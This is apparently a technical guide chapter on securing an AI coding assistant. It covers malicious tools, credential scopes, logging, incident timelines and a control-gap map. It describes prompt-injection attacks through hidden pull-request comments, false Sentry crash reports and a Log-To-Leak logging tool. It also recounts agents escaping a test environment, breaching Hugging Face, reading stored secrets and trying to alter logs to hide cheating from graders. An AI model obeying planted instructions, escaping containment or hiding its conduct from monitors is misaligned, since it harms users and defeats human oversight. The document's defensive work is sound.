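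The study built 1,300 standalone malicious tools and hid harmful code in 5,727 real ones. With the four commercial models for which it gives prices, the average cost per working tool was between 1.3 and 3.3 US cents, so the standalone set would cost an attacker about $17 to $43.

A tool normally receives the developer's request only if the agent passes it on. But tools inherit the agent's file access, so a team that limits what it sends to each tool gains little if those tools can read the cloud key from a file.

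Hu and colleagues tried to detect malicious tools before installation with VirusTotal, two general code analysers and three scanners made for agent tools. They report that these missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Scanners that read source code can't check a tool that runs on its developer's server and shares no code.

These tools came from a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tools are. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so this figure isn't the rate of malicious skills. Cisco also makes one of the scanners that did poorly in the MalTool tests, so it has some interest in the problem looking large.

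### Using the secret without stealing it

The best-documented case of misuse involves the same Azure DevOps server whose credentials Defra traced. Azure DevOps hosts code, wikis and pipelines (automated jobs such as builds). *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold showed in July 2026 that a hidden comment in a pull request could hijack the reviewer's agent.

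The attacker in the demonstration had access to one project. The reviewer had access to that project and a second one, and the agent worked with the reviewer's permissions. When the reviewer asked for a review, the agent started a pipeline in the second project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted its contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. The reviewer's credential never left the machine, and the agent was allowed to make every call it made. The demonstration worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

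Microsoft's server already had a partial defence, wrapping wiki pages and build logs in markers that identify them as outside content, but it returned pull request descriptions without these markers. Adding them there would be worthwhile, though adaptive attackers can usually get past them.

The attack worked only if the attacker could write to a project, the reviewer had wider access than the attacker, and the agent ran tools without asking. Manifold, which sells protection for running agents, describes the wider access as normal, which is plausible because senior developers review a lot of code. Nobody has reported the attack outside Manifold's own tests.

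Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to limit project access and review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Limiting access is good advice, but reviewing changes doesn't help much because the web page doesn't display the hidden comment. No fixed version existed on 21 July.

A token limited to the project under review would have stopped the agent from reading the other project's wiki, whether or not the model obeyed the comment. The team could also remove tools that a review doesn't need. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* notes that administrators can restrict the server to certain areas, such as repositories but not wikis. If that setting is in a file on the developer's machine, however, an attacker who manages to run a shell command might change it, but couldn't change a limit in the token itself this way.

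### Controls on credentials

Narrow scopes are the most useful control because they limit the damage from both theft and misuse, and the remote service enforces them. Finding out which permissions the agent needs is difficult. A team can start with read access to one project and add a permission whenever a legitimate task fails without it. This is tedious for a week or two but produces a much shorter list than guessing in advance.

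*Short lifetimes* limit theft. If a stolen token has $L$ hours left and the team revokes it $R$ hours after the theft, the thief can use it for

$$W = \min(L, R)$$

If the team takes 30 days to notice a theft, the thief can use a key with no expiry for 720 hours, but a one-hour token for at most one. The benefit is smaller against an automated attack like the one through Nx, which can do its damage within minutes. An attacker who still controls the machine can also steal the next token. A short lifetime does nothing against misuse, because the harness keeps supplying the agent with valid tokens. Short lifetimes work best against copies that turn up later, for example in an old log.

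A separate identity for each agent and tool lets the team see which agent or tool made a call and revoke its access without locking out a developer. It also means that a reviewer's agent doesn't inherit the reviewer's broad permissions. But it can create a new confused deputy. If the agent's identity can read a project that a junior developer can't, the developer can ask the agent to read it.

*Token exchange* can fix this. The harness sends an authorization server a token that identifies the developer, along with proof of the agent's identity. The server returns a new token that works for one service and carries only the permissions that the developer and the agent share. The server has to enforce these limits, because the exchange alone doesn't guarantee a narrower token.

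A *secret proxy* is a separate program that holds the credential outside the agent's process. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds it and forwards the request to the service. A malicious tool that searches every file and variable the agent can reach will therefore not find the credential. The proxy must add the credential only to requests for the correct service, because otherwise an attacker could have it sent to their own server.

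A simple proxy would not have stopped the harmful calls in the Azure DevOps case, since it would have added the reviewer's credential to each of them. A stricter proxy can also check what each request does and, for example, allow only reads from one project. This is useful for services that offer only broad permissions, but the team has to maintain the rules itself.

Revoking credentials limits the damage once someone notices an attack. The team needs to know which credentials the agent had, who can revoke them and how long that takes. It also has to look for any new keys or accounts the attacker created, because these can keep working after the original credentials are revoked.

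### The example assistant's token and key

Suppose the example team began in the usual way, with a repository token and a cloud key that a senior developer created by hand. The token can read and write all of the team's repositories, the key has administrator rights, and neither expires. The team replaces them with credentials that belong to the assistant. The new repository token lasts an hour and covers one private project, where it can push new branches and open pull requests but can't merge them or change settings. The new cloud credential lasts 15 minutes and can only read the checkout service's logs.

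| Credential | What a thief gains | What an attacker gains by misusing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token, before | All private code, and the power to rewrite it, until someone revokes the token | Private code from any project, copied into a public one; unreviewed changes to any project |
| Repository token, after | One project's code, and the power to propose changes to it, for up to an hour | A harmful pull request, which a developer still has to approve |
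| Cloud key, before | Customer data, control of the live service, servers at the team's expense and new keys of the thief's own | The same, for as long as the assistant obeys |
| Cloud key, after | The checkout service's logs, for up to 15 minutes | The same logs, if the assistant has a way to send them out |

The logs may contain customers' names and addresses, so the last row still describes a real loss. The team could remove personal data from the logs before the assistant reads them, or give the assistant access only for tasks that need the logs.

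An assistant that could also post replies on the public issue tracker would still have the lethal trifecta, even if each permission looks narrow on its own. The simplest solution is to give the assistant read-only access to the tracker and have a developer post the replies.

The assistant also can no longer change the live service. For most bugs this shouldn't matter, because a developer can merge the fix, and a separate deployment job can release it using its own credential. During an outage, this will cause some delay.

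A proxy running under its own operating-system account can hold both credentials. The proxy is useful even when the shell runs in a virtual machine, because the QClaw results suggest that a sandbox doesn't protect secrets kept inside it.

In the control-gap map, the enforcement column should list "remote service" for the scopes and lifetimes and "operating system" for the proxy's separate account. The evidence is "design only" until the team tests these controls. The team can use the assistant's token to request a second repository, try to merge a pull request, and repeat an allowed request after the token has expired. The services should refuse all three. The team should also revoke a fresh token and measure how long it keeps working, because some services take a while to apply a revocation.

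## Incident reports and what agent logs record

The damage from a stolen token depends partly on how soon the team notices the theft, and the team can only notice what a log or an alert has captured. Observability is therefore a control, although a log alone rarely stops an attack. It is also an attack surface, because logs can contain secrets and text from untrusted sources, and an attacker can disguise a data-stealing tool as a logging tool.

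### The record of one action

A reviewer who looks at an action afterwards needs to know where the instruction came from, what the assistant asked to do, who or what allowed it, which identity it used and what happened. Suppose the example assistant investigates the checkout crash and opens a pull request. A minimal record of that one call could look like this:

| Question | What the harness records | Example |
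|---|---|---|
| Which call was it? | Session, call number, time, and the versions of the model and harness | Session 58, call 14, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Where did the instruction come from? | The developer's request and every outside text in the input, each with a link to a stored copy | A developer's request; error event 9071; issue 212; memory note 7 |
| What did the assistant ask to do? | The tool and its exact arguments | Open a pull request from the branch "fix-checkout" |
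| Who or what allowed it? | The rule that applied, or the person and exactly what they saw | Rule 4: pull requests need no approval |
| Which identity did it use? | The credential's identifier, never its value | Repository token no. 81 |
| What happened? | The result, with the remote service's own reference | Pull request 340 created |

An approval record should include what the approver saw, because IBM's testers found that a web page can contain text that the agent reads but a person can't see. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also suggest logging what each action costs, which helps a team notice an attacker who only wants to run up the team's bill.

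The second row is the weakest because the harness can record which texts were in the model's input, but not which of them the model acted on. In this example, the reviewer has four candidates. The model's written reasoning may narrow them down, but it can be wrong about why the model acted.

Teams can base part of their log format on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request travels through several programs. It represents each step as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the step that caused it. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. Developers had to turn on recording of prompt and reply text, which was off by default because it is often sensitive. The conventions also had no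 dedicated fields for who approved a call or how far to trust its source. A team that uses a standard tracing package with its default settings may therefore get a good record of how long each call took but almost no information about why the assistant made it.

### Making changes to a log visible

An attacker who can edit the log can remove the evidence. One defence is a hash chain, in which the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is a hash function, then

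$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together. If someone changes entry 40, $h_{40}$ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint.

The chain alone is weak against an attacker with full control of the log, who can change entry 40 and recompute everything after it, or cut off the last 20 entries. The harness therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place the attacker can't write to. If it does so every minute, the attacker can rewrite at most the last minute without leaving a mismatch. Sending the full entries to a separate machine is better, because the team can then recover them. Neither method ensures that entries are true, because an attacker who already controls the harness can write false entries from the start, and the chain will protect those too.

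Removing a leaked key from entry 40 would break the hash chain. Teams usually avoid this by keeping sensitive text in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain, so they can delete the text later. For short texts such as phone numbers, the harness should add a long random value before hashing and store that value with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a number by hashing every possible one.

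### Crash reports that carry instructions

The example team's error tracker is an observability tool that monitors the team's product, not the assistant. In June 2026, the firm Tenet Security described an attack called "agentjacking", in which a stranger could use such a tool to attack coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* covers the tests, which involved the popular error tracker Sentry.

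Websites that use Sentry often include a key, called a DSN, in the code they send to every visitor's browser, so that the browser can report crashes. The key can be used to send data but not to read it, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. But anyone who copies the key can submit a false crash report, and Tenet submitted reports containing commands made to look like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the false report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the commands with the developer's privileges. It did so even when the prompt told it to ignore untrusted data.

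Tenet claims a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It says it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and found at least 2,388 organisations with keys that accept such reports. These are Tenet's own figures, and it sells security for agents. It is unclear whether the 85% counts attempts, agents or targets. The 2,388 organisations are those to which a stranger can send a crash report, which a public key allows by design. Some of them may not connect a coding agent to Sentry, so 85% of 2,388 is not the number of companies an attacker could hijack.

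Tenet also says existing security tools miss the attack because there is nothing malicious to detect. That may be true of a tool that looks for known malware, but the planted command still has to do something harmful. If it contacts an unknown server, the network limits on the example assistant's shell should block the connection.

The team can also limit what the assistant reads. The harness could pass on only the type of error, the file and the line number, after checking that the file and line exist in the repository. A developer could release the free text when the assistant needs it. Withholding the free text would sometimes slow down debugging, because what the customer typed may be the cause of the crash. These checks also wouldn't stop a false report that names a real file and sends the assistant looking for a bug that isn't there.

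### A logging tool that sends data out

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, studied an attacker who offers the agent a logging tool. The attacker runs an MCP server that the user has installed next to legitimate ones. The description of one of its tools tells the agent to record the conversation with another of its tools once the task is finished, and gives an official-sounding reason such as compliance. If the agent's normal run is a series of tool calls $t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}$ followed by a reply $r$, the attack adds one call:

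$$\langle t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}, r \rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \langle t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}, t_{\log}, r \rangle$$

The extra call is supposed to send the attacker the user's request, the name of the last server the agent used, that server's response and the agent's reply. The attack counts as successful if the extra call comes directly after the last legitimate one. A separate score gives the share of these four fields that the agent copied correctly.

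The researchers tried 555 requests on five MCP servers (GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, YFinance and the browser tool Playwright) with four models. In 18 of the 20 server-model combinations, the attack succeeded between 62.6% and 100% of the time. It had a 0% success rate in the other two only because GPT-5 couldn't produce valid calls for those servers. The table compares the GitHub results with those for a plain request to log the conversation.

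| Model | Success of a plain request | Success of Log-To-Leak | Fields copied correctly | User tasks completed, without and with Log-To-Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 62.6% | 94.8% | 74.9% and 74.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.0% | 84.9% | 94.1% | 63.5% and 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 86.0% | 71.9% and 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 100% | 93.5% | 72.1% and 50.6% |

The careful wording mattered only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed a plain request almost every time, perhaps because logging sounds harmless, so a model that has learned to resist commands to delete files is less likely to resist a request to keep records.

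The agent usually still did the work, so a user often couldn't tell from the result that anything had gone wrong. GPT-5 was the exception, completing far fewer tasks on GitHub and Mapbox. Claude Sonnet 4 apparently did better under attack. This has no obvious explanation, which suggests that differences of six or seven points here may be chance. The study didn't test whether users would notice the extra call.

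Text-based defences did poorly. With GPT-4o on GitHub, Prompt Sandwiching (repeating the user's request) lowered the attack success rate from 62.6% to 59.6%, and having a model audit the tool descriptions lowered it to 55.4%. A detector that looks for instructions flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions, but also 85.5% of harmless ones, presumably because tool descriptions normally contain instructions. Hu and colleagues recommend that the harness authorise such secondary calls separately.

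The example team can use a simpler rule and have the harness block all logging tools, because the harness already writes the log and the model never needs a tool for it. An attacker could rename a logging tool, but the harness would still block any tool the team hasn't reviewed.

All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well resist the attack better. The researchers also reproduced the attack in two real products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they gave no success rate for these demonstrations.

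An agent's public output can also help an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues tested an issue assistant that posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed. Anyone could install the assistant on their own repository and use its feedback to improve an attack before trying it on somebody else's project.

### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began during one of OpenAI's own tests. The company was running ExploitGym, which checks whether models can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It ran the test with some of the usual safeguards off so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped that environment, searched for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41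 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The incident is therefore weak evidence about how a coding assistant behaves on an ordinary task. OpenAI says its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it repeated the test with its production harness and system prompt. The incident is much better evidence about detection, because two companies investigated the same events from opposite sides.

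Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and several warnings together revealed the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it had closed the entry point and replaced the affected credentials, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment prompted a separate investigation. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same account on the outside service.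 OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

| Incident | Event | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal package server | From 26 June | OpenAI: partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | To the software's developer on 6 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
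| OpenAI's agents read secrets in OpenAI's own cloud | 19 July | OpenAI, the same day | In the technical report of 26 August |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | Not stated | 30 July |

The last row comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If its dates are right, the first of these events happened roughly three months or more before they were disclosed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

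### Alerts that didn't lead to action

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through the package server and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

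On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made several repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July. The message board's existence and the importance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

So OpenAI's monitoring had worked at least twice. People saw the alerts, and on 27 June they understood a good part of what was happening, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A more detailed log would have done little to fix that, but clear rules on who must be told about an alert and when a run must stop might have helped.

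OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. It expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Had the team applied the new rule to that alert, it would have paused the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

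The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with monitoring, but an attacker with such credentials might be able to disable later alerts. These credentials belong where the monitored systems can't read them.

### Which records made reconstruction possible

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical timeline, which Hugging Face rebuilt from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The company used language models to sort through the actions and says this took hours instead of days.

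Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face cites a second benefit of this approach, which is that none of the credentials in the log left its systems. That is true of the GLM-5.2 run, but the blocked requests had presumably already sent the commercial providers any credentials they contained. A team should remove secrets from a log before sending it to anyone, and choose a model for this work before an incident.

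The log also included decoy activity, which analysts had to separate from real damage. An attacker could just as easily have planted instructions in it for the analysts' model, so a model that reads logs should have no credentials and no way to send anything out.

OpenAI had access to the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked. It used this reasoning to work out why the agents acted as they did and to search past training runs for similar behaviour. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader, and they described these attempts openly in their reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is encouraging for logs the agent can't write to, although a completely successful attempt would also be the hardest to observe.

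OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines don't fully match. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full privileges on an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed access of this kind to 11:34. If both mean the same sandbox, the accounts differ by about seven and a half hours. The companies may have recovered records of different actions. Such records would be easier to match if both logs included a shared reference number, which OpenTelemetry can pass from one service to the next, though an attacker has no reason to pass it on.

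### Time-to-Contain

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define *Time-to-Contain* (TTC) as the time between the start of an incident and the moment when a person or an automatic switch contains it:

$$\mathrm{TTC} = t_{\mathrm{contain}} - t_{\mathrm{start}}$$

The table uses OpenAI's timeline for every time except the end of the Hugging Face intrusion, which is the time of the last recovered action. Dubach confirms that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day.

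| Incident | Start (UTC) | Containment (UTC) | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 5 July | About 9 days |
| Hugging Face, from the first leak of internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 57.6 hours |
| Hugging Face, from the first command run on its servers | 11 July, 16:07 | 13 July, 14:14 | 46.1 hours |
| OpenAI, from the agents' first internet access after the repairs | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 17:37 | 11.7 days |

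The last figure would be larger under a stricter definition of containment, because OpenAI didn't stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July.

TTC consists of the time before an alert and the time after it. In the last row, 11.5 days (98% of the total) passed before the alert of 19 July, and 5.6 hours passed after it. Even that alert concerned other activity inside OpenAI's network. A team with the same pattern would gain far more from earlier detection than from faster response. Response time still mattered, because the agents read the 956 secrets during those 5.6 hours.

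The Hugging Face intrusion began on a Saturday, and access ended on a Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

### How far case reports can be trusted

These incidents became public because someone noticed them and chose, or felt obliged, to report them. The delays above therefore exclude attacks that nobody has detected, and the typical delay for all incidents could be much longer.

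Most of the details come from the companies involved. The Record pointed out that OpenAI's first announcement did not say how long the agents had access before anyone detected them. OpenAI later published a 37-page report that is frank about the missed alerts. It also commissioned a 91-page analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so the account of how OpenAI handled those alerts comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

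Claims about what would have happened deserve particular caution. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms that monitoring would produce. Also, the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, didn't prevent it.

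Finally, we can't calculate a rate from the four incidents, because nobody has published how many agents ran in comparable conditions without incident. The reports are mainly useful to the example team as a source of failures to test for.

### The example assistant's log

The harness, running under its own operating-system account, can write the records and send each one immediately to a store in a separate cloud account. The harness should be able to add entries to this store but not change or delete them. The shell and the model need no access to it. The full texts that the records link to can go into a second store that only two developers can open and that deletes its contents after 90 days.

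Before saving anything, the harness can search for the exact values of known secrets and replace them with their identifiers. This search will miss a password that a customer typed into a crash report, which is one reason to restrict the second store. A developer who wants help reading a log should use a session without credentials or network access.

Unlike OpenAI, the team can stop its assistant with very little disruption. The harness can therefore pause a session automatically when the assistant requests an unknown tool, repeatedly attempts a denied action or tries to reach a forbidden address. A false alarm delays one bug fix until a developer reviews the session.

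Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend measuring TTC in drills, in which the team sets off a safe but detectable incident, such as an endless loop, and times the response. They want the slowest results reported along with the median. If nine drills during office hours take about ten minutes each and one on a Sunday takes 14 hours, the median is still about ten minutes, but a real attacker may well choose a Sunday. The same drill can test the log if a developer who didn't set up the drill tries to work out from the records alone which text started the incident, which credential the assistant used and what changed.

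## Filling in the control-gap map

Most of the example team's entries so far are "design only" and "untested". Companies have made similar tables for conventional computer systems for years, and criticism of those tables is a good guide to what each cell should contain.

### Older coverage maps and their critics

OWASP's *Cyber Defense Matrix* is a grid of five security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) against five kinds of asset (devices, applications, networks, data and users). A comment sent to NIST (2023) argued that the asset dimension reveals many gaps. For instance, a company might be good at detecting attacks on its laptops but unable to detect them in its databases, which a single "detect" score would hide.

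*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, adapts the grid to AI systems. It covers eight kinds of asset and adds governance as a sixth function. A team marks each of the 48 cells as covered, partial or absent. The example assistant's memory file belongs in the row for runtime data, and its credentials in the row for agent identities. Logs have no row, so the team would have no obvious place to record that an attacker could delete them. But the matrix is better than the control-gap map at prompting questions about recovery. For example, one cell suggests rolling back an agent's configuration after an attack, which the example team had not planned for.

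The word "covered" is a weak point in the map because it could describe either a control the team has attacked many times or a product it bought last week and hasn't tested.

Coverage maps based on ATT&CK have the same problem. A company typically colours a technique green when it has at least one rule for detecting it. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues) examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022. The products covered 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, but only 25% to 26% without their low- and medium-risk rules, which analysts are less likely to prioritise. One product had 142 rules for a single technique, while roughly a tenth of techniques had only one rule, yet a coverage map would colour them all green.

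Complete coverage is also unrealistic. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, sometimes because the attack happens on systems the product can't monitor and sometimes because a rule would produce too many false alarms. Virkud and colleagues worry about the misreading "99% Coverage = 99% Secure".

Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes counting the different ways to carry out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell, by editing the Registry or by several other routes. If a company's rules detect two of eight known routes, its coverage is 2/8. Feffer separately scores how hard each signal is to avoid and how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity. This is much more informative than a green square on a heatmap, but the calculator analyzes detection rules without running attacks, so the 2/8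 is still an argument from the rules' design. It also leaves out any route that nobody has catalogued.

A scorecard from SANS, a security training organisation, similarly rates data quality, what the team can see and what it can detect separately. The example team could check whether its log records are complete, whether they include the relevant action, and whether anyone gets an alert.

### Weighing the evidence in a cell

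The evidence column of the control-gap map can contain four kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design argument | The control could work | Bugs, wrong settings and forgotten routes |
| Experiment | The control held or failed against particular attacks | Other attacks and other agents |
| Product test | A particular version held or failed | Later versions and different settings |
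| Incident | The control failed in real use | How often it fails |

One confirmed failure in the version and settings the team uses is enough to write "known to fail", however many earlier tests the control passed, because passing a test only rules out the attack that somebody tried. A failure in another company's product is a good reason to run a test, but the gap should stay "untested" unless the team's control works the same way.

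The number of tests a control needs depends on what enforces it. An operating-system rule should produce the same result every time, so repeating one attempt 20 times adds little, and the team should try different routes instead. A model can respond differently each time, so repetition is useful. If the assistant ignores all 20 instructions that the team plants in test issues, the true rate at which it follows them could still be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level), and an expert attacker would write better instructions than the team.

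Attack success rates from different studies can appear to contradict each other. The arena found a 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, while most of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues had rates above 90%. The team can fill in the gap column without choosing between these numbers. Some attacks succeeded in both studies, so the entry for a model's resistance to injection is "known to fail".

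The rate matters more for planning. Because attackers may be able to practise on their own copy of the assistant, the team should plan for a success rate closer to the adaptive result. The damage from a successful injection depends on the controls behind the model. If the limits on outbound connections work, it may waste a session or produce a bad patch. If they don't, even a 0.5% success rate is too high, because an attacker can keep filing issues.

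The other apparent contradiction concerns sandboxes. Suppose one developer writes "sandbox: on" in the shell row, and another objects that an attacker could use the shell to rewrite the assistant's configuration. They can both be right, because some configuration files are inside the workspace, where a typical sandbox lets the shell write. The team can split the row in two, one for files outside the workspace, which the sandbox protects, and one for the configuration files inside it, which have no control until the team makes them read-only.

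Until then, the team shouldn't count any shell control that depends on a configuration file the shell can change.

### The completed map

Suppose the team has three developers, Ana, Ben and Carla, who ran their first tests on 5 October. The table shows their map, with invented test results. It omits the asset column to save space and lists the owner of each next step in brackets.

| Surface or path | Control | What enforces it | Evidence | Gap | Next step |
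|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Model training; markers around outside text | Model | Experiments: attackers beat strong models | Known to fail | Rely on the limits below; recheck after every model change (Ana) |
| Shell tool: files and host | Disposable virtual machine with one project copy | Operating system and virtualisation software | Design only | Untested | Try to create a file outside the workspace (Ben) |
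| Any source → the agent's configuration | Read-only for the shell's account | Operating system | Design only; Kiro's agent changed its own configuration | Untested | Try to change an unused setting; practise restoring the file (Ben) |
| Session memory | Separate files for approved and unapproved notes | Harness | Design only | Untested | Plant a harmless false fact in an issue (Carla) |
| Credentials | Narrow, short-lived tokens in a proxy | Remote service and operating system | Own test: the host refused a merge | Revocation untested | Revoke a token and time the effect (Ana) |
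| Observability: records | Add-only store in a separate account | Remote service | Own test: the store refused a deletion | Completeness untested | Reconstruct a drill from the records alone (Carla) |
| Observability: response | Automatic pause after repeated denied calls | Harness | Own check of the settings | Switched off | Turn it on with a higher limit (Ben) |
| Installed tools and plug-ins | No sandbox around their code | Nothing | Own check: they run with the developer's permissions | Missing | Move them into the virtual machine or remove them (Ana) |
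| Error event → shell command → token → outside server | Limits on outbound connections | Operating system and proxy | Own test: two of six routes tried, both blocked | Four routes untested | Try the other four (Ben) |
| Any source → network request | List of permitted sites | Proxy | Design only | Untested | Request an unlisted site that the team owns (Ben) |
| Any source → memory write → credentialed call | Unapproved notes stay out of sessions with the cloud key | Harness | Design only | Untested | Look for the planted fact in such a session (Carla) |
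| Any source → credentialed call → bad pull request | A developer reviews every change | Remote service requires the review; a person judges the change | Product test: IBM's testers got bad patches from a similar assistant | Quality of review untested | Submit a harmless flawed patch for review (Carla) |

The map contains all four kinds of gap. The plug-ins have no sandbox, so that control is *missing*. Ben *switched off* the automatic pause after two false alarms and forgot to turn it back on. Most of the other controls are *untested*, and the model's resistance to injection is *known to fail*.

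The same four kinds of gap occur in ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills. The clearest missing control is a sandbox for installed skills. ClawHub's virus scan runs only if the operator supplies a key for the scanning service, and OpenClaw rates the scan "High when enabled". A coverage map would probably show the scan as green even where nobody had enabled it. According to the threat model, sufficiently novel disguises can get past ClawHub's pattern-based scanner. The threat model also rates review by a language model as medium to high in effectiveness but gives no test result to support that rating.

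### Following one path through the rows

A team could easily misjudge the map by reading each row in isolation. A weak control may not matter much if a later control stops the attack, and a row of good controls doesn't help if the attack goes around them.

In the assistant's original set-up, one path runs from an error event to an outside server. As in Tenet's attack through Sentry, a stranger plants a command in a false crash report, and the assistant runs it. The command searches the machine for the repository token and sends it to the stranger's server.

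The team could interrupt this attack at each step. Withholding the free text of crash reports would stop it at the start, but the stranger could file an issue instead. An allow-list for commands is less reliable, as IBM's test showed. Moving the token to a proxy would prevent the command from reading it, but the command could still take private code. Blocking the outbound connection works regardless of which source started the attack or what the attacker wanted to steal.

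Suppose an attack can start from any of the four sources and target the token, private code or customer data. The stolen data can leave through a connection from the shell, a request from the network tool or a repository call that publishes it. If every combination is possible, that gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 theft paths, ignoring the model's own resistance.

| Single control | Theft paths it cuts |
|---|---|
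| Withhold the free text of error events | 9 |
| Keep the repository token in a proxy | 12 |
| Limit connections from the shell only | 12 |
| Stop repository calls from publishing data | 12 |
| Limit connections from both the shell and the network tool | 24 |

The last control cuts the most paths. The 12 remaining paths all go through the repository host, which the assistant must be able to contact. Adding the control in the row above would cut those too. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean* (2026) similarly recommends that defenders of conventional systems look for choke points in sequences of techniques instead of trying to cover every technique.

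Because the proxy is a choke point, a bug in it can reopen many paths at once, so the outbound limits deserve the most thorough testing in the map. The count gives the loss of one source file the same weight as the loss of the customer database, so it is inadequate as a final ranking.

### Which of the 16 pairs remain open

The same control looks less impressive when the team counts the 16 source-sink pairs, because they include damage as well as theft. The count rests on these assumptions:

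- The assistant starts in its original set-up, with no control outside the model.
- A pair closes only when something outside the model blocks every serious harm at that sink.
- The shell can contact only a download-only package mirror, and the network tool can contact only a list of documentation sites.
- No permitted site passes what it receives to an attacker.
- The repository host and the cloud provider stay reachable for credentialed calls.

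The change reduces the number of open pairs from 16 to 12 by closing the four that end in a network request. The four that end in a shell command stay open but become less dangerous, because an attacker can no longer control the shell remotely or send code out through it. A command can still delete the project's files. The limits don't affect memory writes, and credentialed calls still reach the services they need.

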